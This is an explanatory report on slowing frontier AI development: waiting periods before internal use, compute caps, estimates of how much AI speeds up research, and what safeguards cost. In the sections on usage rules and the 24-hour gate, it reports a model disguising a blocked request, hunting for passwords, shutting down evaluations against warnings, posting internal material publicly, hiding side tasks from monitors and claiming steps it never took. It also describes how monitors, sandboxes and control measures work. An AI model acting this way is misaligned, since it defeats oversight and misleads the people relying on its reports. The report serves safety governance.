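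Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait "as an experiment". For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". For example, its researchers could not ask the new model to design a better training method for its successor, though they could ask the previous model.

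During those two weeks, staff may still test the new model, write product code with it, have it search the company's systems for security flaws, or use it for safety research. This last use gives safety researchers a small head start, since they can work with the company's best model before capabilities researchers can. Under annawang's stricter design, staff could use the model only for safety testing, but an auditor could release a particular snapshot early to deal with an emergency, such as a harmful model that a newly trained one could counter.

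Anthropic's rule applies to any model that advances the frontier, while the law Amodei proposes would apply only to one with significantly greater capabilities. But the rule depends on the aim of the research, so a safety project that happened to make the next model more capable would probably be allowed. The rule also binds only Anthropic. If the company released a model during the 14 days, a rival could use it for capabilities research before Anthropic's own researchers could.

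The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a limited one stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. According to the article, pressure from investors and competitors explains why the wait is 14 days rather than the recommended 60 to 90. There are also technical reasons for a longer wait. Very long tasks take time to test, and annawang expects problems to appear more slowly when models work in large groups or have lasting memory.

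### Blocking internal use or capping computing power

In November 2026 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that blocking internal use is a better way to slow AI development than moving computing power away from research. In a reply for the AI Futures Project, elifland and romeo said Hubinger mostly had in mind a system in which blocking depends on a risk assessment. They compared the two methods on their own merits.

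A block on internal use is attractive because it slows research and also keeps the newest model from working on its successor. The AI Futures Project suggested in August that only models trained at least nine months earlier should be allowed to conduct or assist AI research. The group pointed out that this would delay when AI systems could sabotage that research and shape the next model to serve their own goals. Developers would also have nine months to find a model's faults before giving it that opportunity.

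elifland and romeo call this kind of rule a lag, because the permitted models improve over time but stay a set number of months behind. They also consider a freeze, under which the company may never use a model above a fixed level of capability for research.

The alternative is to cap the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of a company that uses 64% of its computing power for this research and 19% to serve customers. A 15% cap would require the company to move about half of its computing power to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that imposing this cap from January 2027 would gain about a year.

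A simple model of research shows how the two methods differ. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows it from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

Labour here includes work by both people and AI, and computing power means the company's research computing. A cap that cuts research computing to a quarter immediately slows progress to about 54% of its previous pace. A lag reduces labour instead. If the older models make research labour 10% less effective, progress continues at about 94% of its previous pace. If they make it half as effective, progress continues at 68%. So a lag slows progress only a little while new models are slightly better than old ones, and much more once each model is a large advance. The calculation somewhat understates the effect of a cap, because AI systems that do research also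 run on the capped computers.

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model shows the same pattern. Compared with limits on computing power, a nine-month lag allows faster progress while AI is less capable and slower progress once it is more capable. The group thinks extra time is worth most late in development, when the danger is greater and more capable models can help with safety research, so this pattern should favour the lag. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) also wants companies to save their delay for the last moment, so that they can study alignment (how to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend) with systems close to superintelligence.

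Even so, elifland and romeo rate caps as "similarly good or slightly better". They value the immediate slowdown from a cap, but think lags and freezes have long-term and structural benefits, and would ideally combine the two. They think it very possible that they will change their minds, and consider the methods close enough in value that advocates should push for whichever is more feasible.

Tadepalli gives another reason to prefer caps. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI, but as AI makes researchers more productive, a company has more reason to buy computing power for their experiments. When Tadepalli counts the growth in computing power separately, AI's share falls below half. A block on new models would have little effect on the rest of the acceleration.

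Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a block would be no easier to enforce, because an auditor who only checked which models researchers were using would miss a forbidden model running on unmonitored computers. The auditor would therefore need a reliable account of all the company's computing power under either rule. Under a block, the auditor would also have to decide whether what a model was doing counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible with some practice. It would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them, in which case safety researchers would lose their head start.

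Hubinger's version would also depend on the quality of the risk assessments. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises a similar system, in which a company must convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thought. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would rely on their own judgement while under heavy pressure to let work continue. Westover expects that companies would continue dangerous work with the auditors' approval. A fixed waiting period avoids this problem because it applies whether or not anyone judges the model safe, but it also ends on schedule even if the model is dangerous.

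### Holding back release while internal use continues

Some delays could make matters worse. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a developer shouldn't hold back a model's release unless it also slows development and internal use. Otherwise the developer keeps building on a model the public can't see, and the gap between internal use and public release grows. If staff start using a model on the first day and the developer postpones its release from day 40 to day 120, that gap triples.

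Like Stix and colleagues, the note's author worries about a model that shapes its own successor. If the successor ends up with bad goals, the decisive mistake has happened before anyone considers releasing it. By then, the successor may be able to appear safe, influence the release decision or escape.

A long delay before release also leaves people outside the company less prepared. They can't study the newest model, use it for safety research or see how far AI has come, while a small group has it to itself. The note's example is Mythos Preview, which the public still couldn't use four months after Anthropic's staff first had it. The note's author tentatively thinks Anthropic should have released the model soon after training it.

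That is a hard case for the argument because the model is skilled at cyberattack. The author accepts that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, but thinks that over several years it may leave defenders less practised and expose the public to larger jumps in capability. The author calls the use of released models in rivals' research "plausibly the biggest downside" of early release, but guesses that the benefits are still greater. The note recommends that once models can fully or almost fully automate AI research, companies should release them to the public before using them for that research.

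A waiting period could let the public use a model before the company uses it for capabilities research. If a company released a model on day 20 and had to wait until day 60 to use it for that research, the public would have it 40 days earlier. Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, this could happen only if the company released the model within two weeks. But The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models. While that pause lasts, a new model could start working on its successor on day 15 with no public release date set.

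The note also lists two laws, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, among the measures that might widen the gap, because they require companies to do certain things before release. A similar requirement that applied before internal use would avoid this, so even someone who doesn't want AI development as a whole to slow down has a reason to start safeguards at the end of training.

### Whether 14 days is far too short

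The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's September proposal to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and offering to slow to 50. Häggström wants the driver to stop, and after reading about the 14-day rule he changed the 50 to 85.

Häggström estimates the total delay from the rule by supposing that Anthropic builds six more generations of its models before it can no longer stop them from becoming more powerful. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Häggström calls this optimistic, because there may be fewer than six generations left and research will continue during the waits. The AI Futures Project forecasts a shorter delay, of two to four weeks. By Häggström's method, the law that Amodei proposes would add up to a delay of 360 to 540 days, but Anthropic has not offered to wait that long if its competitors don't.

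Lifland agrees that 14 days is too short and would extend even the 60 to 90 days. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. Amodei thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland still welcomes the 14-day rule, partly as practice. The company will learn whether its staff can tell capabilities research from other work, and how much they miss the new model. If it published the results, they would be the first direct evidence of how much a developer loses by waiting.

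The value of a delay also depends on what people do with it. Besides the 14-day rule, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei says the postponement helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is a substantial result, though the company could have moved the staff without postponing anything.

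An economic model suggests that the safety work matters much more than the delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Gan assumes that development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces that chance to 51% without delaying any new capability. If the initial chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. Among the rules Gan tested that also cut capabilities research, the best one lowers the chance by less than about one more percentage point.

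This is a serious challenge to anyone who values delay for its own sake, but the model leaves little room for delay to help. It limits how long any capability can be postponed, and it assumes that what safety research lacks is computing power. Legislators passing a law, or outside evaluators who have to watch an AI system at work for a month, need time much more than they need extra computers.

### Whether slowing down does harm

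Others think slowing AI development is itself dangerous. The forum contributor wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and that a pause now might mean superintelligence is never developed. In the short run, wolajacy writes, AI progress depends on investment, which depends on momentum and market sentiment. If a pause frightened investors, an "AI winter" would probably follow, and restarting development would be difficult.

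In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) thinks the risk of failing to restart is low because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compares the worry to someone on fire not wanting the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. The analogy holds only if the danger is as obvious as a fire, and wolajacy would presumably dispute that it is.

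The argument wolajacy makes is about a pause, whereas a company under a waiting period can continue to train models, sell them and raise money. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the 14-day rule and the training delay. It's hard to tell from one morning's trading why investors bought, but they didn't seem to be panicking. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) similarly distinguishes between halting AI and resuming later in a worse position, which Leicht thinks would be a blunder, and adjusting the speed of development to what institutions can handle, which Leicht is more open to. Leicht's worry about the second approach is that policymakers will adopt a badly designed rule because nobody has worked out a good one.

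Delay does more immediate harm if AI would have saved lives in the meantime. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A waiting period would add more to such losses if medical progress depends on models that don't exist yet than if it depends on better use of existing ones. The think tank IFP argues that slower automation of AI research needn't slow innovation overall, because spreading existing capabilities more widely would bring such large gains. A hospital could use a new model on the day of its release, even if the developer still had to wait before using it to build the next one.

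## How much a new model speeds up its developer's research

How much a developer loses by waiting for a new model depends on how much better that model is at research than the one it replaces. There is plenty of evidence that AI helps AI researchers, some of it dramatic, but nearly all of it compares researchers with AI to researchers without it, rather than to researchers with the previous model.

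The evidence also covers three different effects. AI can speed up a single task, increase what a researcher gets done in a week, and increase the pace at which a company's models improve. The largest reported gains are in task speed and researcher output, but how much a delay sets a developer back depends on the pace of model improvement.

### Why faster coding doesn't speed up progress equally

Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half reading, planning, talking to colleagues and studying results. A model that makes coding four times as fast, and helps with nothing else, cuts the week's work to five-eighths of a week, so the researcher gets 1.6 times as much done. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could do the same mix of work only twice as fast.

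Checking the model's work uses up some of the time it saves. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes a session in which the model wrote a technical tutorial and the user caught four factual errors, even after asking it to check its facts. In another session, a user asked the model to make some code run faster. After finishing, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to try for a lucky measurement, so the number of experiments would overstate how productive the session was.

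Output per person usually rises less than speed on tasks, but there are exceptions because a model sometimes does useful work that staff could not have done at all. METR (2026) therefore surveyed people about speed and value separately, defining value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable".

Overall progress speeds up even less, because faster researchers still have the same number of chips. They have to test promising ideas in large experiments, so if they have twice as many ideas, more ideas will have to wait for chips. Some AI progress also comes from larger training runs, which don't speed up when researchers have better ideas.

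Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates these steps for a company where everyone works four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. By Greenblatt's formula for labour and computing power, which has an exponent of 0.55 on labour, research methods would improve about 2.15 times as fast. If better methods account for two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest, overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. The exponents are guesses. With a labour exponent of 0.3, overall progress would be about 1.3 times as fast, and with 0.7, about 2.1 times.

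Estimates of how much faster staff would have to work to double overall progress vary widely. Redwood Research estimates about 5.3 times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates about 10 times, partly because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need increasing help to maintain the new pace. In April, Anthropic estimated about 40 times, roughly ten times the 4× that its staff reported. Redwood Research is very sceptical of that figure and suspects that Anthropic's survey measured something vaguer than working speed.

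How much a delay would slow research depends on which side of this disagreement is right. By Redwood Research's formula, a model that made every researcher twice as fast would speed up overall progress by about 31%. If it takes a fortyfold increase to double progress, the same model would add only about 14%, and going without it would slow research much less.

### Asking staff and timing them

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source programmers, randomly assigning each of their tasks to be done with or without AI. The programmers thought AI had reduced the time their tasks took by about 20%, but on average it had increased it by about 20%.

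The trial is long out of date as a measure of what AI can do. The programmers used early-2025 models, and some had little experience with AI tools. But it is still the best reason to distrust people's impressions of how fast they work.

METR later wanted to repeat the trial but couldn't, because too many developers preferred to use AI for everything. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, takes this as a sign that the benefit had become large, and says respondents to METR's surveys estimated it at around 2×. The inference seems right, although people also refuse to give up tools just because they enjoy them.

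Sixteen Anthropic staff surveyed about Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview, reported an average gain of about 2.5×. Technical staff reported a geometric mean gain of about 4× from Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI. By November, according to Cotra, staff were informally reporting about 12× from Anthropic's internal models.

These numbers are hard to interpret because Anthropic published very little about the April survey, and the answer depends heavily on the question. If staff estimated how long the past week's work would have taken without AI, the figure would include many small jobs that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. Redwood Research prefers to ask how much faster everyone would have to work without AI to be as productive as they are with it. Its low-confidence guess for Mythos Preview on that measure was about 1.55×, and about 1.75× for research engineering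 alone.

In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) also criticised a survey of the company's staff. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and badly framed, and earlier research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

Anthropic was cautious about the 4× figure. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In a separate survey of 18 staff, only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and Anthropic suspected that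 this person might have changed their answer after discussing it.

### Counting code

In *When AI Builds Itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that each contributor was merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Productivity is harder to measure than code, but Kwa tried to estimate how much more research this represents.

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula implies that writing eight times as much code multiplies research output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This result hardly depends on whether extra code can replace other research work. If it can't, researchers would have shifted their time away from coding, so producing eight times as much code would take an enormous speed-up per hour. A smaller speed-up would be enough if code can replace other work, because researchers would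 then have spent nearly all their time coding. Kwa gets between about 2.7 and 3.1 for most plausible cases.

Kwa then adjusts for the quality of the code. AI probably speeds up routine coding more than the coding that matters most, which lowers the estimate to between 2.3× and 2.7×. AI also tends to write more lines for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, and a correction from the middle of that range lowers the estimate to about 2×. Researchers may also be writing code that contributes little. Kwa's examples from METR include an elaborate chart of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Kwa settles on about 2.5×, which counts only AI's help with coding.

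Even the 2.8× figure measures output per person. By the formula for labour and computing power, that increase would speed up research by about 1.8×, before accounting for the part of AI progress that comes from larger training runs.

The quarterly figures are more useful for judging a delay, because they show what happened when a new model arrived. Kwa reports that code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when staff probably had Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, when staff got Mythos Preview, and to 8 times in the second. Some of the rise would have happened anyway as people learned to use the tools better. But staff had Mythos Preview for only the last five weeks of the first quarter, so that quarter's average may understate its effect.

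### Measuring the pace of progress

Another approach is to measure how fast the models improve, rather than looking at staff. Anthropic does this with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. If the score has recently been rising twice as fast as before, models are improving twice as fast at whatever the benchmarks measure.

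In April, Anthropic found that its models' scores had risen 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as in the period before, depending on where it divided the two. It attributed the faster rise to human research. The people responsible for the main advances said in interviews that AI had not helped them significantly, although Anthropic couldn't publish the details.

By autumn a new estimate was available. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR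 settled on a speedup of roughly 2 times, but would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3.

Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause. The 80% that METR attributes to AI is a much more tentative guess, and outsiders can't check it because of redactions in METR's report.

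In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's report to estimate how much of the change was due to AI. They put the speed-up from AI at 1.7×. Crediting AI with 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives roughly the same figure. The result surprised them, because in August even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They wrote quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that these would change the main conclusions. Their estimate also has all the weaknesses of METR's, since it is based on it.

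Estimates of the speed-up rose through the year, and people without access to internal data tended to guess too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and that Anthropic put it at 1.5 or more in its system card for Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. In the public version of a document from August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

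Using these figures to judge a delay still has two problems. First, as Anthropic pointed out in April, the pace of progress before a model arrives reflects help from earlier models. Second, the new model's own contribution appears only in later models, months after the developer has to decide whether to hold it back. Redwood Research replies that if weak models already speed up research a lot, stronger ones should speed it up more. That is a fair point about the direction of change, but it leaves open how much any one model adds.

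The other problem is that benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measure of the longest tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take humans. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in the original version, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially after METR added much longer tasks.

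Models did much worse on work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If the bottleneck in research is choosing what to work on, a model that can code for twice as long may speed research up only slightly. The tests cover public models, though, and a developer's newest internal model may be better at both kinds of work.

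### What a single delay costs

Most of the evidence measures each model's speed-up against research without AI. In those terms, a block of *d* days costs:

days lost = *d* × (1 − old speed-up ÷ new speed-up)

Suppose, as an invented example, that the old model speeds up research 1.5 times and the new one 1.8 times. Research with the old model then runs five-sixths as fast as with the new one, so the company loses a sixth of the wait. A 24-hour gate sets research back 4 hours. Anthropic's 14-day wait would set it back about 2.3 days, and a 75-day wait, the middle of the range in Amodei's proposed law, would set it back 12.5 days.

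The answer changes a great deal if the new model is a larger jump:

| Speed-up, old to new | 24-hour gate | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1.6 | 1.5 hours | 0.9 days | 4.7 days |
| 1.5 to 1.8 | 4 hours | 2.3 days | 12.5 days |
| 1.5 to 3 | 12 hours | 7 days | 37.5 days |
| 1.5 to 6 | 18 hours | 10.5 days | 56 days |

Only the ratio matters, so going from 3 to 3.6 costs exactly as much as going from 1.5 to 1.8. A single block can never cost more than its own length, however good the new model is. (Losses that build up over several generations of models are another matter.)

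If staff need a few weeks to learn how to use a new model, a two-week block on using it postpones that learning. They reach full speed two weeks later than they would have, so the company loses about as much as if they had been at full speed from the start.

Existing evidence allows a rough estimate for a large jump. Staff reported that their individual output rose to about 2.5× with Opus 4.6 and about 4× with Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's method converts these figures into overall progress multipliers of about 1.44 and 1.76, which give a loss of about two and a half days for a 14-day block. Using the per-person figures in the formula without converting them would give a loss of more than five days.

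The code counts give a similar answer. With Kwa's square root and then the same conversion, a rise from 2.5 to 5.8 times as much code corresponds to a rise from about 1.19 to 1.41 times as much overall progress. A 14-day block would then delay research by about 2.2 days. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both calculations use the same uncertain exponents and both come from one company.

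Self-reports are somewhat more trustworthy here than elsewhere because, if staff exaggerate the benefit of both models equally, most of the exaggeration cancels out in the ratio. It doesn't cancel if they are especially excited about the new model. The two surveys also used different kinds of average, and the kind used for Opus 4.6 tends to come out higher, so these figures probably understate the real jump somewhat.

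As another check, one version of the AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026, compared with 1.7 times in November. If one new model had caused all of that change, blocking it for 14 days would have delayed Anthropic's progress by about four days. If three models had contributed equally, blocking each for 14 days would have caused a delay of about a day and a half per model.

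In 2026, a 14-day block on one new model probably set Anthropic's progress back by one to four days. That isn't trivial for a company that plans in weeks, but it is far less than the full two weeks. The estimate could be badly wrong for a model with a new kind of ability, such as choosing research directions well, because past data wouldn't show the effect in advance.

### How to measure it properly

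The missing comparison is between a new model and the previous one, in real research, at the same company and at the same time.

A company could measure the speedup from a new model by randomly choosing half of its research teams to get the new snapshot immediately. The other half would keep the old model for a few weeks, and each team would have the same computing power. METR couldn't repeat its trial because software developers refused to work without AI, but they would probably object much less to working with the model they had used the day before.

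A good measure would be how long each team took to reach a goal set beforehand, such as training a small model to a certain score with a fixed amount of computing power. For less well-defined work, senior researchers could rate the results without knowing which model the team had used. Counting lines of code or experiments wouldn't be enough, for the reasons Kwa and Anthropic's own examples illustrate.

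The experiment would have flaws. A company has a limited number of teams, good ideas would spread from one group to the other, and some research takes months to produce results. Repeating the experiment with each new snapshot, and swapping the groups, would help make up for the small number of teams. Comparing a team's work before and after a fixed waiting period would be easier but less reliable, because staff who know the end date may save their hardest problems until then.

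A good survey would be cheaper. Redwood Research recommends publishing the exact question, asking employees who understand the different meanings of productivity, and preferably having an outside organisation run the survey. Staff who had used both models for a month could estimate how many days of work with the new one they would have given up to get it two weeks earlier.

Companies may not want to publish even this ratio, since rivals could use it to judge how good the new model is. But an evaluator with the kind of access METR had during its eleven weeks inside Anthropic could collect the figures and publish them a few months late, when they would be less useful to rivals.

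## What each kind of safeguard costs, from usage rules to evaluation gates

If a two-week block on a new model sets a leading company back by one to four days, the company can probably bear it. But that estimate covers only the time staff spend without the newest model. Safeguards also use engineers' time and computing power, and they rule out some uses of a model altogether. Some of these burdens arise once per model and others every day, so a safeguard that causes no delay can set a company back more over a year than one that blocks all use for two weeks.

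### Usage rules

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind about internal use and found that some already had usage rules. Two limited access to their helpful-only models to staff who applied with a legitimate research need, and granted it only for a limited time. One of the two also logged all inputs to and outputs from its internal models and kept the logs for at least 30 days. The other applied protections against misuse, including cyber and biological misuse, while staff were using its models. A third company said only that its approach was "nuanced" and depended on the product and the type of harm.

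The companies differed more on formal requirements. One had none for internal use, while another required as much risk management for internal use as for release. OpenAI answered that its framework would require extra safeguards during development for any model that had reached, or looked likely to reach, the critical level of capability, and that it had no such model. By August 2026 it thought Astra might be such a model. The companies described their own rules, which may be looser in practice than they sound in a survey.

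Logging is almost free. Suppose a company's staff and agents use a trillion tokens a day (a token is a fragment of text about four characters long). Thirty days of logs would fill about 120 terabytes, which would cost about $2,400 a month to store at roughly $20 per terabyte per month. For comparison, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, the tenth of its researchers who used the most tokens each used more than $7,000 worth a day, at the prices customers pay. A developer also has to keep the logs secure, since they put many of its secrets in one place. Unless somebody reads the logs routinely, they only help investigators reconstruct an accident afterwards.

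Limits on helpful-only models are cheap because few people need those models. Testers and safety researchers do, but an engineer fixing a data pipeline is unlikely to ask for anything that the ordinary version refuses. If 40 researchers renewed their access every month, and each renewal took an hour of staff time, the renewals would take up about a quarter of one full-time job.

Limits on what the ordinary model may do are harder to get right. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has an "auto mode" that lets a model work without asking for approval at every step, while software blocks actions that look risky. According to Anthropic, auto mode once blocked an early version of Mythos Preview from starting a process with extra permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then disguised the same request and tried again, and auto mode blocked that too. This is a good result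 for a safeguard that lets nearly all work continue.

But the company also found that the model most often tried to get around restrictions when it lacked the access it needed for its task. It sometimes tried to start the job in a less restricted environment when its own was too restrictive, or went looking for a password when it didn't have one for a service. So a limit that is too tight can leave work unfinished and also take up the company's time investigating the model's attempts to finish it anyway.

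### A 24-hour gate

Anthropic's check of Mythos Preview in February 2026 is the best-documented gate on internal use. Until then, the company let staff use a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. This time, it gave only a small group of testers access to the first usable version, and kept that version out of Claude Code and other internal tools in which a model acts on its own.

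Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) then ran about a dozen light assessments in parallel. An automated auditor put the model through simulated situations, once normally and once while researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. Other assessments tested whether the model deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities, how well it could evade safeguards, and how much it could work out without writing down its reasoning. The team replayed a week of real requests that staff had made to coding agents to see how the new model would handle them. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys. The team combined its findings into one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block.

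The recommendation was to go ahead. The team had found no sign of coherent goals that conflicted with the company's. The model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure, and it once told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it. But it was clearly better than its predecessor at finishing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps that it hadn't.

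For a model about 20% better at research than the last one, waiting a day loses about four hours of research. Anthropic doesn't say how many people took part in the check, but if each assessment took three people a full day, the total was about 36 working days. A company that did this for six models a year would lose about a day of research and need roughly one full-time employee for the testing, which is very little for a large AI company.

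However, Anthropic acknowledges that the check missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only in monitored use. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation, it shut down all similar evaluations across the company, despite specific warnings to be careful. An early version also posted internal technical material on a public web page against the user's wishes, and early versions repeatedly searched computers' memory for passwords that Anthropic had chosen not to give them. The company counted a few dozen significant incidents and admitted that it had not known how risky the early versions were when it began using them.

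It gives three reasons for the failure. The worst behaviour was rare and appeared in long sessions on networked computers, which the automated auditor has trouble simulating convincingly. Because only a small group used the model, it was tried on fewer kinds of work than it would be in general use. The testers also had only 24 hours, so they concentrated on blatant failures.

Anthropic still thought the check was worthwhile and said it would repeat it for future models. It plans to rehearse the tests on an earlier snapshot and to run more of them inside the tools its staff actually use.

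### Continuous monitoring

OpenAI was already monitoring its internal coding agents before the summer of 2026. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that an earlier monitor had covered tens of millions of coding sessions over five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of which came from the company's own staff testing the system. At six or seven alerts a day, with two people spending an hour on each, the work would occupy fewer than two full-time investigators. No real session reached the top level of severity, which OpenAI had reserved for rare, serious behaviour such as scheming.

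The system OpenAI introduced in August covers much more. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as its Sol model can use tools. For Astra, the requirement extends to all use with tools. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

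OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) divides the system into four automated layers, with people responding at the end. The investigators that need the most computing review only what the less demanding layers pass on, which limits the overhead. OpenAI still estimates that overhead at roughly 20% of the inference computing it monitors, meaning the computing used to produce a model's output rather than to update its weights. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that the company won't pass the cost on to customers and hasn't said what share of its computing it monitors.

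That share determines the total cost:

total overhead = share of research computing monitored × monitoring overhead

If monitoring adds 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers, and that inference makes up 30% of a company's research computing, the total overhead is 30% × 20%, or 6%. If it makes up 10%, the total is 2%, and if the company monitored everything, the total would be 20%. In a training run, monitoring covers only the part that produces attempts, so if that part uses half of the computing and learning from the attempts uses the other half, monitoring adds about 10% to the run.

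For a company with a fixed amount of computing power, the 6% overhead of monitoring at the 30% level leaves about 94% of that power for research. By Greenblatt's formula, research would then go about 2.6% more slowly, a loss of nine or ten days over a year. Monitoring everything would set research back about a month. A 14-day block on a model that is 20% better sets it back a little over two days, so a year of monitoring at the 30% level causes about as much delay as four such blocks.

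Stopping a model quickly requires dedicated infrastructure. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every inference job in the company's research infrastructure and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. If Control Room goes down, model output stops too. This design is safer, but it means that outages interrupt research. If the system failed for an hour a month, researchers would lose half a day of model output a year.

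### Isolation, and stopping work to build it

Isolation limits what a model can reach if it misbehaves. It costs least when built in advance, but OpenAI had to build much of its isolation in a hurry.

On 20 July, as part of that summer's emergency stop, OpenAI shut down the service that ran code for its training jobs. The company reports that the computing used for reinforcement learning then fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to Forlini, OpenAI had never paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns until then.

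The new rules require stronger sandboxes (sealed environments) for any job that runs code written by a model. They also separate risky jobs from the internet, so that breaking into one job or service isn't enough to reach it. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first, so some capabilities research stayed stalled for longer.

OpenAI published one measurement of the effect on research. From 7 August, work with Astra could run only in higher-security environments. Over the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

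Those percentages imply that Astra had accounted for about a quarter of the computing used by all the models, and that total use fell by only about 2%. Researchers had mostly switched to models they could still use. This is the closest thing to direct evidence for Gould and Bostock's argument that research continues with the best model still available.

The chips stayed busy, but the research may have been less useful. About an eighth of the computing moved from Astra to other models, and researchers presumably had a reason for preferring Astra. If the replacement work was worth half as much, the company lost another 6% or so of its output from these jobs. The week also came after the July shutdown had already cut activity, and most of the Astra work just before it was testing the new safeguards. The figures therefore suggest that restricting one model reduces output only slightly, but they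 don't show how much was lost to the broader shutdown.

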